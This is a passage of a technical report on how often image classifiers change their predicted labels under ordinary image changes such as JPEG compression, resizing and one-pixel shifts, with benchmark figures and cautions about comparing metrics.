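# Prediction stability of image classifiers under ordinary image changes, and what it means for reliability

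## What does it mean for a prediction to be stable?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "water bottle" or "backpack". Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose parameters are learned from large sets of labeled pictures. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly. Stability is a different property. A prediction is stable if it stays the same when the picture changes in a specified way. This report considers mild changes that leave the content the same to a person.

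Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "water bottle", but when someone resaves it as a JPEG at slightly lower quality, the classifier labels the copy "bubble", even though the two look identical. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) got these two labels from MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, on two photographs that an untouched phone took one second apart. They also saved raw phone photographs as JPEGs at three quality settings, and 7.6% of the photographs got a correct label at one setting and an incorrect label at another.

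### From the file to the label

Before an image reaches the network, software decodes the file into a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The *resnet50* page in the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, lists the next steps for ResNet-50, a standard classifier with 1,000 possible labels. The software resizes the image to 256 pixels on its shorter side and cuts out the central square of 224 by 224 pixels. It then rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, subtracts a fixed mean from each color channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation. All these steps, including decoding, are called preprocessing. Resizing shrinks a phone photograph of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels about twelvefold along each side, so each pixel the network receives replaces roughly 140 original ones.

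The network turns the remaining 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 × 3) into 1,000 raw scores, one per label. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{1000}$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The label with the highest logit also has the highest probability. This top label is often the only part of the output that a user sees.

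Ordinary processing can change an image at any point before it reaches the network. The camera compresses the image when saving it, a website or messaging app may shrink and recompress it, and preprocessing resizes it again. Preprocessing also differs between systems. For a newer set of ResNet-50 parameters, the same documentation page gives a resize to 232 pixels instead of 256. According to PyTorch's guide to its pretrained models, there is no standard preprocessing method because the right one depends on how the model was trained, and using the wrong one can produce incorrect outputs. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch*, a 2026 comparison of the speed of input pipelines, also documents differences in cropping, rounding and resizing between tools that nominally do the same job.

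### What compression and resizing do to pixels

JPEG makes files smaller by discarding the detail that human vision is least sensitive to. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) outline the steps in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*. The encoder separates brightness from color and stores the color at reduced resolution. It cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from flat to finely checkered, with a coefficient giving each pattern's strength. Then it divides every coefficient by a number from a table and rounds the result to an integer.

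Most of the loss comes from the rounding. In the JPEG standard's sample table, the divisor for a block's average brightness is 16, so a coefficient of −415 becomes −26 in the file and −416 after decoding, an error of only 1. The divisor for the finest checkered pattern is 99, so a coefficient of 40 rounds to 0 and the pattern is permanently lost from the block. The quality setting scales these divisors. Even quality 100 loses some detail, because the encoder still rounds the coefficients and reduces the color resolution. Pillow, the usual Python image library, saves JPEGs at quality 75 by default. A "clean" test image, meaning the image before the change under test, has therefore often already lost some detail to JPEG.

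To compute each pixel of a resized image, software finds the matching position in the old image and takes a weighted average of the pixels around it, with weights that depend on their offset from that position (Shocher, 2026, *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*). If an image shrinks by a factor of eight, each new pixel should summarize about eight old ones in each direction. Some tools widen the averaging window to match. Others keep it fixed, so the common bilinear method uses only two of the eight. Fine textures can then turn into coarse patterns that were never in the scene, which is called aliasing.

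Parmar and colleagues found that Pillow widened the window of pixels it averages when shrinking an image, while three other common libraries, including PyTorch, did not by default. An older version of PyTorch's *Resize* page carried a warning that the same resize gave different pixels depending on how the program held the image in memory, which could significantly affect a network's performance. PyTorch changed the default in version 0.17 to remove the inconsistency. Libraries also round differently. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) shows one resizing method turning a 6 by 6 test pattern, built to exaggerate the effect, all black in Pillow and all white in OpenCV, another popular library. The gap is much smaller on real photographs. Shocher also points out that halving an image twice generally does not give the same pixels as quartering it once.

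### Flips, margins and confidence

A toy classifier with three labels is enough to show how such pixel changes reach the top label. Say the original photograph gets these logits and probabilities, and the recompressed copy gets slightly different ones:

| Label | Logit, original | Probability | Logit, copy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | 4.0 | 53.5% | 3.8 | 46.0% |
| Bubble | 3.8 | 43.8% | 3.9 | 50.9% |
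| Backpack | 1.0 | 2.7% | 1.1 | 3.1% |

The softmax confidence is the probability of the top label, 53.5% for the original. The margin is the highest logit minus the second highest, here 0.2. The logit displacement is the list of changes in the logits, which for recompression was −0.2, +0.1 and +0.1. No single logit changed by more than 0.2, but the gap between the first two changed by 0.3, which was more than the margin, so "bubble" became the top label. With a margin of 2, the same displacement would not have changed the top label.

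A change of top label between the clean image and its perturbed version is a flip. The flip rate is the share of test images that flip under a stated perturbation $T$ at a stated strength. If $\hat{y}(x)$ is the top label for image $x$, then over $N$ images

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(T(x_i)) \neq \hat{y}(x_i)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree. The correct label appears nowhere in the formula. Anyone can measure a flip rate on pictures that nobody has labeled, which is convenient, but the result then cannot show whether either prediction was right.

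Checking only the top label can also miss large changes in a classifier's confidence. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two neighboring video frames of a fox that look the same to a person. The score for "fox" was 27% on one frame and 63% on the next. A system that reports an animal only above 50% would report the fox in one frame and miss it in the other, whether or not "fox" was the top label in both. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016), compression raised the top label's probability on some images and lowered it on others. The probability fell on average, and compression had the least effect where it was already high.

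### Ordinary changes, attacks and changes of content

An attacker searches for an adversarial perturbation, typically by calculating how each pixel affects the network's scores, shifting all the pixels slightly in the most damaging direction, and repeating, while keeping the total change too small to see. Ordinary perturbations aren't designed against a particular model. A phone, for example, compresses every photograph the same way, regardless of which classifier will process it. Zheng and colleagues treated it as an open question in 2016 whether imperceptible changes could alter a label unintentionally, and they documented that compression, resizing and cropping routinely do. An attacker looks for the worst change within a limit, whereas a flip rate measures how often one kind of change alters the label across many images. A classifier with a low flip rate under JPEG compression may therefore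 still have no defense against an attacker.

Some changes alter what the picture shows. A crop can cut a bottle out of the frame, or snow can cover a road sign. A new label may then be correct, and counting it as an instability would penalize the right output. Whether a change alters the content often depends on its strength. Trimming ten pixels from the edge of a photograph is usually harmless, but trimming half of it can remove the object being classified.

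Researchers can check that their perturbations are mild enough, though few checks are conclusive. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) showed 360 perturbed images and 60 clean ones to a model that can describe pictures, without revealing the original labels. The model assigned all 420 images to their original classes. This is reassuring, but a model rather than a person judged the images, and the check left out the study's retinal scans, where a lay viewer would be least able to tell whether something important had changed.

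### Equal accuracy, different labels

Take 1,000 test images. A classifier gets 900 right, someone recompresses all the images, and it again gets 900 right. Yet 60 labels have changed. One way this can happen:

| Outcome | Images | Flip? | Effect on number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 25 | Yes | −25 |
| Wrong to right | 25 | Yes | +25 |
| Wrong to another wrong label | 10 | Yes | 0 |
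| Unchanged (875 right, 65 wrong) | 940 | No | 0 |

The flip rate is 6% and the change in accuracy is zero. Accuracy registers only the difference between the first two rows. Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TIVS*, state this as an identity: the change in the number correct equals the wrong-to-right changes minus the right-to-wrong ones. They also ran into a clean case of it. A model answered 78.1% of 64 yes-or-no questions about images correctly both before and after they shuffled its internal representation of each image, but four answers differed, two in each direction. (With only two possible answers, the third row of the table is always empty.)

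Equal accuracy means that the first two rows match, but it doesn't determine how large they are. In the example, the classifier gets 900 images right each time, which allows anywhere from 0 to 200 flips, because each flip includes at least one wrong label and there are only 200 wrong labels in total. Cidon and colleagues saw the same cancellation with JPEG files. Accuracy rose slightly as compression got heavier, from 54.0% at quality 100 to 54.3% at 85 and 54.5% at 50, in the same test that produced the 7.6% of contradictory labels.

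Papers differ in which label changes they count. Cidon and colleagues' "instability" requires one right and one wrong label, so it would be 5% for the table above instead of 6%. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test of models that process images and text, separates harmful flips (right to wrong) from helpful ones (wrong to right). The denominator can also differ. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), a study of language models, divides the right-to-wrong changes by all the items tested, which gives 2.5% here; dividing by the 900 images that were right at first gives 2.8%. Leaving out wrong-to-wrong changes makes sense if the only concern is lost accuracy, but less sense if another program uses the label, for example to sort pictures into folders, because a change from one wrong label to another can still change where a picture is put.

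### Robustness, calibration and repeatability

Robustness is a model's ability to maintain its performance under changed conditions, and stability is one part of it. If we measured only accuracy, the classifier in the table would appear perfectly robust to recompression, even though 60 of its predicted labels changed.

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Measuring calibration on one version of the images shows how far to trust the confidence on that version, but doesn't directly show whether the labels will change on another. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, Kalita and Singh found no significant correlation between calibration error and a score that combines how stable the label and the confidence are (r = −0.21), although 16 cases are too few to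 rule out a weak correlation.

Repeatability means that the same software gives the same label each time it processes the same file. If the labels differ, the cause lies in the computation. The two photographs of the water bottle did not test repeatability, because sensor noise had made their pixels slightly different. When a system varies from run to run, some of its apparent flips are not caused by the perturbation. *Labels, Sources and Routes* corrects for this by repeating the unchanged input and subtracting the rate at which its label changes.

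### Why a flip rate needs its conditions

A flip rate means little on its own. Kalita and Singh applied the same mild changes to four datasets: small photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10), larger ones (STL-10), landscapes and street scenes (Intel-Scene), and retinal scans (OCTMNIST). The flip rates are averages for four pretrained networks, each with a new final layer for the dataset.

| Change | CIFAR-10, 32×32 pixels | STL-10, 96×96 | Intel-Scene, 150×150 | OCTMNIST, 28×28 |
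|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 21.7% | 5.1% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Faint random noise | 6.1% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 21.9% |
| Rotation by 2° | 9.8% | 3.6% | 5.2% | 0.0% |

Among the photographs, JPEG compression flips more predictions when the images are smaller. Parmar and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compressed faces at different sizes. This is probably partly because JPEG's 8-pixel blocks each span a quarter of the width of a 32-pixel image but only about a nineteenth of the width of a 150-pixel one. Resolution alone doesn't explain the results for the retinal scans, though. They are the smallest images, yet JPEG hardly affects their predictions, while noise that flips few predictions on photographs flips more than a fifth of those on the scans.

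The 0.0% does not measure stability, because the networks received exactly the same scans twice. Kalita and Singh rotated images by moving whole pixels to the nearest grid position. On a 28-pixel image, a 2° rotation moves even the corner pixels by less than half a pixel both horizontally and vertically, so rounding to the grid puts every pixel back where it was.

The flip rate also depends on the type of change, even on a fixed dataset. *Prune-and-Merge* (2026) reports a flip rate of 4.7% under rotation and 1.1% under mirroring for ViT-Base, a widely used network. Software can matter even more. Shocher shrank 50 photographs from 2,047 to 255 pixels, once directly and once in five steps, and compared the top labels from ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Between 2% and 34% of the labels differed, depending on the library and method. To be usable, a flip rate should therefore be reported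 with the perturbation and its strength, the resolution at which it was applied, the dataset, the model, and preferably the software.

A classifier can have a flip rate of zero and still be inaccurate, so zero is not the goal. One that labels every picture "water bottle" never flips under any perturbation, but it is right only 0.1% of the time on a test set with 1,000 equally common labels. This failure is easy to miss when it affects only some images. The 65 images in the earlier table that were wrong both times count toward stability as much as the 875 that were right. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) makes the same point about language models in multiple-choice tests, where a question that always gets the same wrong answer never flips. A classifier is useful because its output depends on what is in the picture, so the label should stay the same when the photograph is resaved and change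 when someone replaces the bottle with a backpack.

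## How often do predictions change when an image is shifted, resized or compressed?

Moving an ordinary photograph by one pixel changes ResNet-50's top label about 5% of the time, but published figures for such small changes range from 1% to about 40%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the kind of image tested and in what researchers counted as a change.

### One-pixel shifts in older networks

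The best-known figure for how often shifting an image by a single pixel changes a classifier's top label is 30%, from Azulay and Weiss (2018), *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* They tested six networks on 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes that researchers use to train and test classifiers. All six networks were convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters at every position in the image, so one might expect a shift to make no difference.

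Azulay and Weiss made the one-pixel change in four ways:

- They cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and then repeated the cut one pixel further along the diagonal.
- They shrank the whole photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it somewhere on a black background and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same with a background blended from the colors of nearby pixels instead of black.
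- They left the small picture where it was on the black background and enlarged it from 100 pixels to 101.

They didn't search for a harmful shift, as an attacker would. Every photograph got the same small change.

The 30% figure comes from the small pictures on a background. For ordinary crops, the listed rates range from 5% to 14%. PyTorch's version of ResNet-50 changed its label on 6.1% of ordinary crops and on 20% of the small pictures on a black background. For the version in Keras, another neural network library, the figures were 14% and 29%. The two versions share an architecture, so the difference must come from their training or preprocessing.

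Predictions change more often when an image looks unlike the training photographs, few of which resemble a 100-pixel picture in a black square. When Azulay and Weiss made the embedded picture about 220 pixels wide, close to the networks' usual input, the rate of changed predictions fell to about 10%. They also sorted ordinary crops, which had no black border, by how closely each one resembled its ten nearest training images. Predictions almost never changed for the most typical photographs, while the rate for the least typical approached 30%. Predictions are thus much steadier for a centered close-up of a dog than for a distant shot of the same dog among other objects, and an average over a test set doesn't show this difference.

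A flip can result from a negligible change in the scores when two labels are nearly tied, so Azulay and Weiss also measured how far the probability of the original top class moved, up or down, averaged over all images. It moved by 3 to 6 percentage points for ordinary crops and by 3 to 9 for the small pictures on a black background. These averages include the many images that kept their label, so near-ties can't explain the whole effect.

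### Benchmarks for corruptions and small steps

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built two public test sets from ImageNet photographs. The first, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions, among them noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five strengths each. It measures errors rather than flips, and its stronger settings go well beyond mild changes. Because some corruptions are harder than others, the benchmark divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate under corruption $c$ at strength $s$, the score of network $f$ is

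$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

JPEG compression increases ResNet-50's error more than AlexNet's, although ResNet-50 still makes fewer errors on compressed images. ResNet-50's average error rises from 24% on clean images to about 47% on compressed ones, an increase of about 23 percentage points. AlexNet's rises from 43.5% to about 61%, an increase of about 17 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich score both the error and the increase relative to AlexNet, which is set at 100%. ResNet-50 scores 77% for the error and 132% for the increase.

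The second test set, ImageNet-P, is about stability. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames under one of ten mild changes. In a translation sequence, for example, the photograph slides sideways by one pixel per frame. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the top label differs from the label on the frame before. With $m$ sequences of $n$ frames,

$$\text{FP} = \frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j^{(i)}) \neq f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\right]$$

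The benchmark compares each noisy frame with the clean image, because noisy frames don't build on one another. In the other sequences, it compares each frame with the one before it, so a label that changes at one step and changes back at the next counts as two flips, even though the first and last frames have the same label.

Hendrycks and Dietterich then divide this probability by AlexNet's and name the ratio the "flip rate". ResNet-50's average of 58% on ImageNet-P therefore doesn't mean that 58% of its labels changed. They also list AlexNet's own probabilities, which makes it possible to convert the ratios back:

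| Change | AlexNet, flip probability | ResNet-50, ratio to AlexNet | ResNet-50, flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.7% | 59% | 14.0% |
| Change of scale | 23.5% | 48% | 11.3% |
| Rotation | 13.1% | 52% | 6.8% |
| Shift by one pixel | 11.0% | 44% | 4.8% |
| Zoom blur | 5.9% | 72% | 4.3% |
| Brightness | 4.9% | 62% | 3.0% |

A step in scale flips ResNet-50's label more than twice as often as a step in zoom blur, although the ratio is highest for zoom blur and among the lowest for scale. The smaller ResNet-18 flips more often than ResNet-50, at 15.6% per step in scale. Small probabilities also add up over a sequence, so at 4.8% per step, the label of a photograph that slides by 30 pixels changes about one and a half times on average.

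Some products show the user five suggestions instead of one, so the benchmark also scores how much the list of the top five labels changes. Swapping the first two labels counts 2, and swapping the fifth with the sixth counts 1. When images were resized step by step, ResNet-18 averaged 3.6 per step, equivalent to almost two swaps of neighboring labels within the list.

### Larger models and the 40% figure

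More recent models learn from far more data. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions. OpenCLIP is an open version, here trained on 2 billion such pairs, and Meta's DINOv2 learned from pictures without labels. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether this much data had solved the problem of one-pixel shifts. After the usual resize to 256 pixels, they moved the 224-pixel crop by one pixel. This removes one column or row of pixels and adds a new one on the opposite side, much as turning a camera very slightly would. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stayed in view in every possible crop, to keep the content the same.

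They report that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40% of the images. The representation, or embedding, is the list of numbers a network computes before anything assigns a label, and other software can use it to search for similar pictures. Shifman and Weiss looked up the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class and counted a change if a different picture came first after the shift. The 40% also refers to the worst of the possible one-pixel shifts for each image, rather than a random one. They measured label changes too, and these were far rarer:

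| Model | Different nearest picture, random shift | Different nearest picture, worst shift | Different label, random shift | Different label, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.0% | 53.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 18.0% | 43.0% | 5.6% | 14.6% |
| DINOv2 | 15.2% | 37.6% | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| AFC | 3.5% | 10.2% | 1.0% | 2.7% |

A tiny change in the embedding can change which picture is nearest, because several among 1,300 pictures of golf balls may be almost equally similar to the one in question. This matters for image search but is weak evidence about whether a classifier will still answer "golf ball". Larger shifts change labels more often. At nine pixels, DINOv2's label changed on 4.1% of the images for a random shift and on 15.8% for the worst shift.

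AFC, in the last row, is a network whose design guarantees the same output under cyclic shifts, where pixels that leave one edge of the image reappear at the opposite edge. Real cameras don't produce such shifts, and under realistic ones AFC could still return a different nearest picture for 10.2% of the images (11% in the paper's abstract). It was still the most stable of the four, but its accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 84.1% for DINOv2.

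The ResNet-50 row agrees fairly well with the older work. A one-pixel shift changed that network's label 5.5% of the time here, 4.8% on ImageNet-P and 6.1% in the PyTorch version that Azulay and Weiss tested, even though the three teams cropped and shifted the images differently. The outlier is the Keras version that Azulay and Weiss tested, at 14%. Newer models can be steadier: DINOv2's label changed 2.4% of the time, less than half the usual ResNet-50 rate. But OpenCLIP did no better than ResNet-50.

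### JPEG and other edits on CLIP and DINOv2

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (April 2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested four CLIP and two DINOv2 models on nine ordinary changes other than shifts: JPEG compression, brightness, contrast, Gaussian noise, defocus blur, glass blur, elastic distortion, fog and frost. Two of the CLIP models were ResNets. The other four models were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information from all the patches at every layer. JPEG quality ranged from 30 to 70, so even the mildest setting compressed images slightly more than Pillow's default of 75.

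Liu and colleagues also looked at the embedding first. These models scale every embedding to length 1, which puts it on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. For each image and each type of change, they computed the embeddings at five evenly spaced strengths and found the smallest ball that contains them all, along with the embedding of the original. Writing $P(x,k)$ for image $x$ changed at strength $k$, and $f$ for the model, the metric is the smallest radius $r$ for which some center $c$ satisfies

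$$\lVert f(P(x,k)) - c \rVert_2 \le r \quad \text{for every strength } k$$

The radius is 0 if the change never moves the embedding and 1 if the embeddings spread evenly around the sphere. The largest angle between any two embeddings is a simpler metric, but it can understate the spread. For example, three embeddings spaced evenly around a circle cancel out completely, but the simpler metric scores them only 0.75, where 1 is the worst.

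Under JPEG compression, the average radius on ImageNet was 0.084 for a CLIP transformer and 0.038 for a DINOv2 transformer of the same size. If two embeddings on opposite sides determine the ball, the angle between them is about 10 degrees for CLIP and 4 degrees for DINOv2. Under defocus blur, CLIP had the smaller radius, at 0.108 compared with 0.146 for DINOv2, so neither training method was more stable under both changes.

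The CLIP transformers had smaller radii than the CLIP ResNets under all nine changes. Model size doesn't seem to explain this, because the transformer was the larger model in one pair (86 million parameters against 38 million) and the smaller in the other (304 million against 420 million). Size also had no consistent effect, since larger CLIP models were generally less steady than smaller ones but the larger DINOv2 model was steadier.

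Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy, because a radius doesn't show how many labels are wrong. They used the model from each family that was most accurate on clean images. CLIP chose the written class name that best matched the picture, and DINOv2 had an extra final layer trained on labeled images. Food101 is a dataset of 101 kinds of food. The table gives the loss in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the strengths.

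| Change | CLIP, ImageNet (68.4% clean) | DINOv2, ImageNet (86.6%) | CLIP, Food101 (92.0%) | DINOv2, Food101 (94.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 30–70 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Brightness | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Defocus blur | 8.3 | 4.4 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| Glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Elastic distortion | 4.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
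| Fog | 2.4 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 | 12.7 | 9.1 |

Accuracy gains on some images offset losses on others, so each net loss is only a lower limit on the flip rate. JPEG compression must therefore have changed at least 3.3% of CLIP's predicted labels on ImageNet. Across the nine changes, the correlation between average radius and lost accuracy was 0.89 to 0.94, depending on the dataset and model. The radius can be computed without labels, so a developer could use it to find out which kinds of processing are likely to reduce accuracy most.

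The embedding can also record how a picture was processed, so two pictures can apparently count as similar partly because they were compressed the same way. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) describes a test in which each picture got its label from the most similar pictures in a training set. In one setup, the training pictures with the correct label had the same processing as the test picture. In another, the pictures with wrong labels did. Of the processing types compared, JPEG compression had the greatest effect on the predictions, followed by sharpening and resizing.

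### Flip rates for six mild changes

Kalita and Singh, whose rates for JPEG, noise and rotation appeared earlier, measured flips directly and used milder settings. They tested four convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2), with every layer frozen except the new final one. Each run used 1,000 test images, and they repeated every combination with three random seeds. They changed each image at its original size, then resized it to the 224 pixels that the networks take. The full table adds three more changes and gives the pixel distance between the clean and changed images in parentheses.

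| Change | CIFAR-10, 32 pixels | STL-10, 96 pixels | Intel-Scene, 150 pixels | OCTMNIST, 28 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 21.7% (9.3) | 5.1% (8.5) | 3.2% (7.5) | 2.3% (0.6) |
| Rotation by 2° | 9.8% (15.2) | 3.6% (39.0) | 5.2% (50.9) | 0.0% (0.0) |
| Slight blur | 9.1% (5.5) | 2.2% (5.3) | 2.5% (7.6) | 14.9% (6.1) |
| Faint random noise | 6.1% (2.6) | 1.8% (2.6) | 2.0% (2.6) | 21.9% (2.6) |
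| Brightness, up 10% | 2.8% (19.1) | 0.9% (18.0) | 1.2% (18.1) | 3.7% (8.3) |
| Contrast, up 10% | 2.5% (7.6) | 0.7% (7.7) | 1.1% (8.0) | 3.6% (5.4) |

They ran the same test on three vision transformers. Averaged over the six changes, the flip rate on CIFAR-10 was about 5% for the transformers and 9% for the convolutional networks. On STL-10 it was 0.9% against 2.4%. The gap was much smaller for the scenes (2.1% against 2.5%) and the retinal scans (6.9% against 7.7%). On the three photograph datasets the transformers were also more accurate, so their architecture may not be the only reason for the difference.

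#### Why JPEG affects small images so much

JPEG compression changes nearly seven times as many predictions on CIFAR-10 as on Intel-Scene. One reason is that each JPEG block covers a larger share of a CIFAR-10 image. After the images are enlarged to 224 pixels, an error that fills one block is 56 pixels wide for CIFAR-10 and only 12 for Intel-Scene. The fine detail that JPEG discards from a CIFAR-10 image can include most of a dog's ear.

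But CIFAR-10 predictions are also easier to flip in general. Changes in brightness and contrast don't depend on image size, yet each flips about 2.3 times as many predictions on CIFAR-10 as on Intel-Scene. If we take that as the baseline, image size accounts for roughly another factor of three under JPEG compression.

The two datasets have different kinds of classes, so this split is crude. STL-10 is a closer match to CIFAR-10, because both contain ten classes of animals and objects. JPEG compression flips 4.3 times as many predictions on CIFAR-10 as on STL-10, but brightness changes flip 3.1 times as many and contrast changes 3.6 times as many, so most of the difference between these two datasets isn't specific to JPEG. Enlarging CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images blurs them, and the networks are less accurate on them (84% to 88%, against 95% to 97% on STL-10), so many predictions probably have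 small margins even before the images are changed further. The 21.7% figure is a poor estimate for phone photographs, because they are shrunk rather than enlarged.

#### Why pixel distance is a poor guide

Each distance in the table is the square root of the summed squared differences over all 150,528 input values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the brightness change moves a typical value by about 13 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale and JPEG by about 6, yet JPEG flips almost eight times as many predictions. On Intel-Scene, the rotation produces 20 times the distance of the noise but only 2.6 times as many flips. The noise has a distance of 2.6 on all four datasets, but its flip rate ranges from 1.8% to 21.9%.

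Pixel distance measures how much an image changed but not in what way. Brightening a picture raises all its values and leaves edges and shapes where they were, while JPEG compression alters the pattern within each block. Whether a prediction flips depends on how far the change moves the logits compared with the margin. A pixel distance near zero is still informative. JPEG barely changes the retinal scans (0.6), which probably explains why it flips so few of their labels.

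### Resizing and low resolution

When Azulay and Weiss enlarged a small embedded picture by one pixel, they got flip rates of the same order as for a one-pixel shift. On ImageNet-P, a small step in scale flips ResNet-50's label more often than a step of rotation does. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* reports that Pillow and OpenCV resize real photographs slightly differently, and that these differences are enough to cause wrong predictions.

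It's less clear whether resizing is especially harmful or just another small change to the pixels. In the comparison of direct and stepwise shrinking, Shocher tested this by adding random noise to the directly shrunk image. The noise matched the overall size of the difference between the two routes. Where the choice of route had changed 34% of the labels, the noise changed about 50%. With Pillow's bicubic method, both figures were 6%. These results don't suggest that classifiers are more sensitive to the choice of route than to noise of equal size, but with only 50 photographs, the uncertainties are wide.

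Some images have little detail to begin with, such as those from surveillance cameras or of distant objects. *LR0.FM* (Pathak, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) tested 66 models from ten families that, like CLIP, match images with text. The researchers shrank images from 15 datasets to between 128 and 16 pixels, then enlarged them to each model's input size. The average accuracy of one model, EVA-CLIP, fell only slightly from 69.6% at full resolution to 68.8% at 128 pixels, then dropped to 65.2% at 64 pixels, 53.5% at 32 and 28.1% at 16. Accuracy fell similarly for two other models of the same size.

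By the same reasoning, at least 16% of EVA-CLIP's labels must have changed when images were shrunk to 32 pixels, averaged over the datasets. Not all of these changes count as instability, because shrinking an image that much can remove the details that distinguish one class from another. Pathak and colleagues show many wrong labels that a person would find reasonable, such as "bald eagle" for a vulture.

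Their work also exposes a problem with scoring robustness as a ratio. A common score divides accuracy on the degraded images by accuracy on the clean ones. One model was right on only 2.7% of a set of aircraft pictures at full resolution and on 1% at 16 pixels, which is no better than guessing among its 100 classes. The ratio is 37%, among the best in the benchmark. To correct for this, Pathak and colleagues multiply the ratio by

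$$1 - e^{-200\,E^2}$$

where $E$ is the clean accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing. For a competent model this factor is close to 1. For the aircraft example $E$ is only 0.017, and the score drops from 37% to about 2%.

Larger models generally kept more of their accuracy at low resolution, whereas Liu and colleagues found that larger CLIP models had less stable embeddings. These results don't necessarily conflict, because one is about accuracy after heavy shrinking and the other is about embeddings under different edits. Both studies found CLIP's ResNets less robust than its transformers. Models with a larger input size did worse at low resolution. According to Pathak and colleagues, this is probably because a 16-pixel image must be enlarged more to fill the input.

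### Figures that should not be compared

Many of the percentages above look alike but measure different things. The last column lists comparisons that would mislead.

| Figure | What it measures | Do not compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, Azulay and Weiss | Label flips after a one-pixel change to a 100-pixel picture on a background | Rates for ordinary crops, which were 5% to 14% in the same study |
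| 58%, Hendrycks and Dietterich | ResNet-50's flip probability relative to AlexNet's, averaged over ten changes | Any share of images or labels |
| 11.3%, Hendrycks and Dietterich | ResNet-50's label flips between neighboring frames as the scale changes | Flips between the clean image and one that is much larger or smaller |
| About 40%, Shifman and Weiss | A different nearest picture after the worst one-pixel shift | Label flips after a random shift, which were 2.4% for DINOv2 and 5.6% for OpenCLIP |
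| 0.084, Liu and colleagues | Spread of CLIP's embeddings under JPEG compression | A flip rate of 8.4% or a loss of 8.4 points |
| 3.3 points, Liu and colleagues | CLIP's net loss of accuracy on ImageNet under JPEG at quality 30 to 70 | Flip rates, which can be higher because gains and losses cancel |
| 21.7%, Kalita and Singh | Label flips after JPEG at quality 75 on 32-pixel images | Rates for photographs of ordinary size |
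| 34%, Shocher | Different labels after two ways of shrinking the same 50 photographs | Flips between an original and a single resized copy |
| 53.5%, Pathak and colleagues | EVA-CLIP's accuracy at 32 pixels, averaged over 15 datasets | Flip rates, or accuracy on ImageNet alone |

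## Do different devices and software give different answers for the same scene?

Cidon and colleagues photographed the same pictures on a screen with five phones and ran MobileNetV2 on the unedited photos. For 14% to 17% of the pictures, the model was right on one phone's photo and wrong on another's. The researchers describe their work as the first systematic study of how real phones affect a classifier's answers.

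### From the sensor to the label

A photograph passes through several devices and programs before a classifier labels it, and two systems can differ at every stage. The sensor adds random noise to every picture. Each point on a typical sensor measures only red, green or blue light, so a chip called the image signal processor fills in the missing colors. The chip also corrects for the lens, adjusts the color balance and reduces the noise. Manufacturers design these steps differently, and some phones vary them with the scene. The phone then compresses the picture. In the study, the Samsung phone saved JPEGs and the iPhone saved HEIF files, a newer format.

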